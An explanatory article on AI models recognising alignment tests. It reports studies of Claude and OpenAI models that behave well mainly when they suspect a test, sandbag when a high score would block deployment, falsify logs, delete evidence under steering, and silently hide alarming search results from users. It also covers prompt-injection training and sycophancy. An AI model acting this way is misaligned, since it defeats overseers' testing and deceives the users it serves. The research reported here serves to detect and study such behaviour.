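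The larger problem is for measurement. Let *q* be the share of test scenarios that the model treats as tests, and let *r_A* and *r_U* be its rates of misbehaviour when it does and doesn't treat them so. The test measures

$$R_{\text{test}} = q\,r_A + (1-q)\,r_U$$

while the rate in real use is close to *r_U*, if the model rarely suspects a test there. Suppose *r_A* is 0% and *r_U* is 20%. If training raises *q* from 0.2 to 0.8 and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls from 16% to 4%, but the model is as dangerous as before.

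Leaving out the transcripts with stated suspicions helps only a little. On 100 of the training-like honeypots, Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, but it voiced suspicion more than 80% of the time. Excluding those transcripts leaves fewer than 20, too few to rule out a true misbehaviour rate of about 15%. The older Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the same set. Sonnet 4.5 may also have been suspicious in some of the remaining cases without saying so.

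### Where the suspicion comes from

Honeypot training is an obvious possible cause of Sonnet 4.5's suspicion that it is being tested. When Anthropic searched the later stages of the model's training, it found that the model remarked on tests mostly in environments about high-stakes agent behaviour. Anthropic expects that the suspicion is related to its harmlessness training, which had come to cover behaviours similar to those in the tests.

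Opus 4.5 is evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model reports that it never trained on anything resembling a honeypot, though its training did include users' requests about situations with a convenient unethical solution. An early version stated suspicions of being tested less often than Sonnet 4.5, but the rate rose during training and ended at a similar level. In the automated audits, Opus 4.5 discussed the possibility of a test in fewer than 10% of investigations. Anthropic's tentative explanation is that it had also trained the model to think about the motives behind users' prompts, and testing the model is one possible motive.

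The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that honeypots had no effect. Haiku 4.5, which was trained on them, stated suspicions most often. Anthropic attributes the lower rate in Opus 4.5 to removing parts of the training process that had accidentally encouraged this kind of reasoning. Honeypots may well be one of several sources of it.

OpenAI has reported that test awareness can increase without any alignment data. *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026) revisits a result from a study that OpenAI published with Apollo Research in September 2025. During one stretch of RL for OpenAI's o3 model, the share of alignment tests in which the model reasoned that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This training aimed only at capabilities, came before any safety training, and included no alignment environments. On capability tests,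 the share stayed at zero.

A wider habit, which OpenAI calls metagaming, did increase in both kinds of test. It covers any reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored that goes beyond what the task describes. RL may encourage metagaming because working out what a grader checks often helps a model score well. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, since in one test metagaming became more common while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. Incentives also mattered. In a question-answering test, reasoning about evaluation rose when the model had learned that a high score would block its deployment, but not when a low score would.

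Later alignment training affected metagaming unevenly. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and falsification from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the question-answering test where a high score blocks deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and deliberate underperformance from 1.7% to 10.8%. The log test showed the largest drops, but OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model became honest or stopped mentioning the grader.

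The 2025 study also trained models specifically not to act covertly against their instructions. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about this and related work, Hobbhahn reported that some of the alignment training at least doubled evaluation awareness. This happened in a short training run, even though the researchers had removed examples of models reasoning about being tested from an early stage of the training data. Filtering out such examples is therefore not enough, because the scenarios still look like tests and a model can learn from their appearance alone.

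Hobbhahn believes that Sonnet 4.5's awareness came mostly from alignment training and that the awareness in OpenAI's experiment came mostly from capabilities training, so the two may be different kinds of awareness. That would fit the difference in how the models behave. Claude models rarely misbehave when they say they are being tested, whereas the OpenAI model often reasoned about graders and misbehaved anyway.

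### Suppressing the signs of suspicion

To estimate how a suspicious model would behave if it took a scenario for real, developers can interfere with its internal state. Anthropic looked for directions in Sonnet 4.5's internal states that seemed to represent fiction, fakery or testing. Ten of them were sparse-autoencoder features. The researchers obtained four others by feeding the model two contrasting texts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", and subtracting one internal state from the other. They then pushed the model away from one direction **v** at a time, at every token *t*:

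$$h_t \leftarrow h_t - \alpha \mathbf{v}$$

The researchers chose α by trial and error, since a value that is too small has no effect and one that is too large makes the model write nonsense. The table gives the results for three sets of scenarios.

| Scenarios | Stated suspicion, normally | Misbehaviour, normally | Misbehaviour with suspicion suppressed | Misbehaviour of Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
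| Honeypots like those in training (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Framing someone for a crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the training-like honeypots, all 14 directions made the model voice suspicion less often, and some made it misbehave. Ten random features applied at the same strength never caused misbehaviour, so it probably isn't just a result of disturbing the network. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness.

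How much of the apparent progress may have come from recognising the test depends on the scenarios. On research sabotage, Sonnet 4.5 still did far better than Sonnet 4 under suppression, which is good evidence of a real improvement. On the honeypots like those in training, suppressing the direction with the worst result gave 8% or 9%, which is indistinguishable from Sonnet 4's 11% with 100 prompts. If suppressing that direction removed only the suspicion, most of the apparent progress on this set might have come from recognising the test. The directions with more moderate effects suggest a smaller share.

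One example shows why the results are hard to interpret. Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant that has been improperly sharing a company's techniques with students, and it learns that it could delete the evidence without leaving a record. Normally it refuses to do so, without saying that it suspects a test. With the direction for "testing" suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should. The normal refusal may have depended on an unstated suspicion that the scenario was a test. But suppressing the direction may also have weakened the model's reasoning, so that it simply used whatever tools were available.

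A direction could also combine suspicion with something like ethical caution, so that suppressing it would remove both. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the contrasting texts contain nothing about good or bad conduct, but it can't exclude the possibility. Suppression raised misbehaviour more in an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 than in the final one, in some cases above Sonnet 4's rate. Anthropic takes this as a sign that later training also improved the model in ways unrelated to suspicion. But suppression removed nearly all stated suspicion in the earlier version and left more of it in the final one, so the final model may have looked safer partly because its suspicion was less completely suppressed.

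Anthropic also examined 1,000 undisturbed answers from that earlier version. Among the answers that didn't mention a test, stronger activity in four of the suspicion features was weakly correlated with better behaviour, and most of the variation in behaviour had other causes.

Suppression had less effect in Opus 4.5. Anthropic found no change in research sabotage or framing, and a slight rise in blackmail that random features didn't produce. Misbehaviour rose modestly in the automated audits, but random features caused a smaller rise too, so the disturbance alone explains some of the increase. Anthropic judges that Opus 4.5's behaviour depends less on evaluation awareness than Sonnet 4.5's does, although the directions and tests differed slightly. This fits with removing the honeypots from training. It also means that how often a model mentions tests is a poor guide to how much they affect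 its behaviour, since the two models mentioned them about equally often.

The OpenAI and Apollo study edited the model's written reasoning instead. According to Hobbhahn, covert behaviour increased when the researchers deleted passages about being evaluated and let the model continue, and decreased when they inserted such passages from other transcripts. Neither effect was complete, possibly because deleting a written remark leaves the internal suspicion in place.

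### Alarming search results that the model ignored

Training a model against one kind of attack can also affect its ordinary tool use. A prompt injection is an attack hidden in material a model reads while working, such as a web page that tells it to ignore its user. Anthropic trains Claude to disregard these attacks, often without mentioning them.

Anthropic reports that when a simulated user asked an early version of Opus 4.5 what it would like to look up, the model searched for news about interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. The auditing model, which was inventing the search results, returned reports that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team amid a scandal. Opus 4.5 didn't mention the reports and instead wrote a cheerful summary of progress in the field from its existing knowledge. The user couldn't see the search results, so the summary misled them.

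Anthropic attributes this to its prompt-injection training. Features for prompt injections, for ignoring them, and for holding back one's true thoughts were active as the model read the results and began its answer. The researchers then found the same pattern in some of a random sample of RL transcripts, including one in which the model silently ignored an injected instruction to write in capitals. This evidence makes the explanation plausible, but a stronger test would be to retrain the model without the injection data and see whether the behaviour disappears.

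The model was right that the reports were fake. But they contained only bad news, whereas a prompt injection normally includes instructions that try to make a model do something. The model seems to have reacted to how suspicious the text looked. Real news can be just as alarming, and a model with this habit might hide it from a user who needs it. If the training data included true but startling search results that the model should report, alarming content would not reliably indicate an attack.

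Better recognition would solve only part of the problem, because the user may want to know about a suspicious result even when it is fake. Anthropic trained the model to say nothing about such material. When Anthropic then had the model write analyses of the conversation, in 12 out of 30 it raised the concern that its answer was uncooperative or deceptive. Training the model to mention the suspicious material briefly would avoid this, whatever the data mixture.

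Opus 4.5 contains another link between style and wrongdoing. A feature for fraud and deception became active when users asked the model to play a human character, even in a harmless exercise for call-centre staff. The model still took part in the exercise, but a model that already associates role play with deceit may need little further training to start refusing role play.

### Testing on real conversations

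Prompts from real use lack the staged details that reveal a test. OpenAI found metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of recent internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's answers in another sample. Suspicion is evidently much rarer in real use than in alignment tests, though these rates can't be compared precisely with Anthropic's 13% because the models and definitions differ.

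OpenAI now uses real traffic to predict how a model will behave after release, a method it calls deployment simulation. Its studies cover several reasoning models in the GPT-5 series and track 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, from lying about tool use to producing forbidden sexual content. The conversations come from ChatGPT users who allow the company to use their data, and automatic filters first remove identifying information. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* argues that conventional test suites can be too narrow to show how, or how often, a new model will misbehave, but still recommends them for rare and extreme situations.

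Real traffic provides the least evidence about those situations. Suppose one conversation in a million gives an agent a serious temptation, and the model gives in 10% of the time. A sample of a million conversations would contain about one temptation and probably no misbehaviour, while 100 honeypots contain 100 temptations. Before releasing Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic checked about 10% of the model's actions in its staff's coding work and found no more concerning behaviour than with earlier models. That shows good conduct in ordinary engineering, but it has the same limit, because such work seldom gives a model much reason to misbehave.

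As a compromise, developers can test new models on real conversations in which earlier models failed. Anthropic did this for sycophancy, using conversations that users had submitted as feedback. It chose 260 points at which a Claude model had agreed with someone who seemed to have lost touch with reality, such as a user claiming a grandiose scientific discovery, and had newer models write the next answer. Some of these conversations already contained several answers endorsing the user's belief, so the new model had to contradict what came before. Haiku 4.5 did better than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic attributes to training that favoured pushing back, sometimes harshly. Selecting failures makes the test harder than ordinary use, but it also exaggerates the improvement when newer models are compared with the original answers. Even the old model would probably do better on a second attempt, because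 the researchers chose conversations in which its first answer had been bad.
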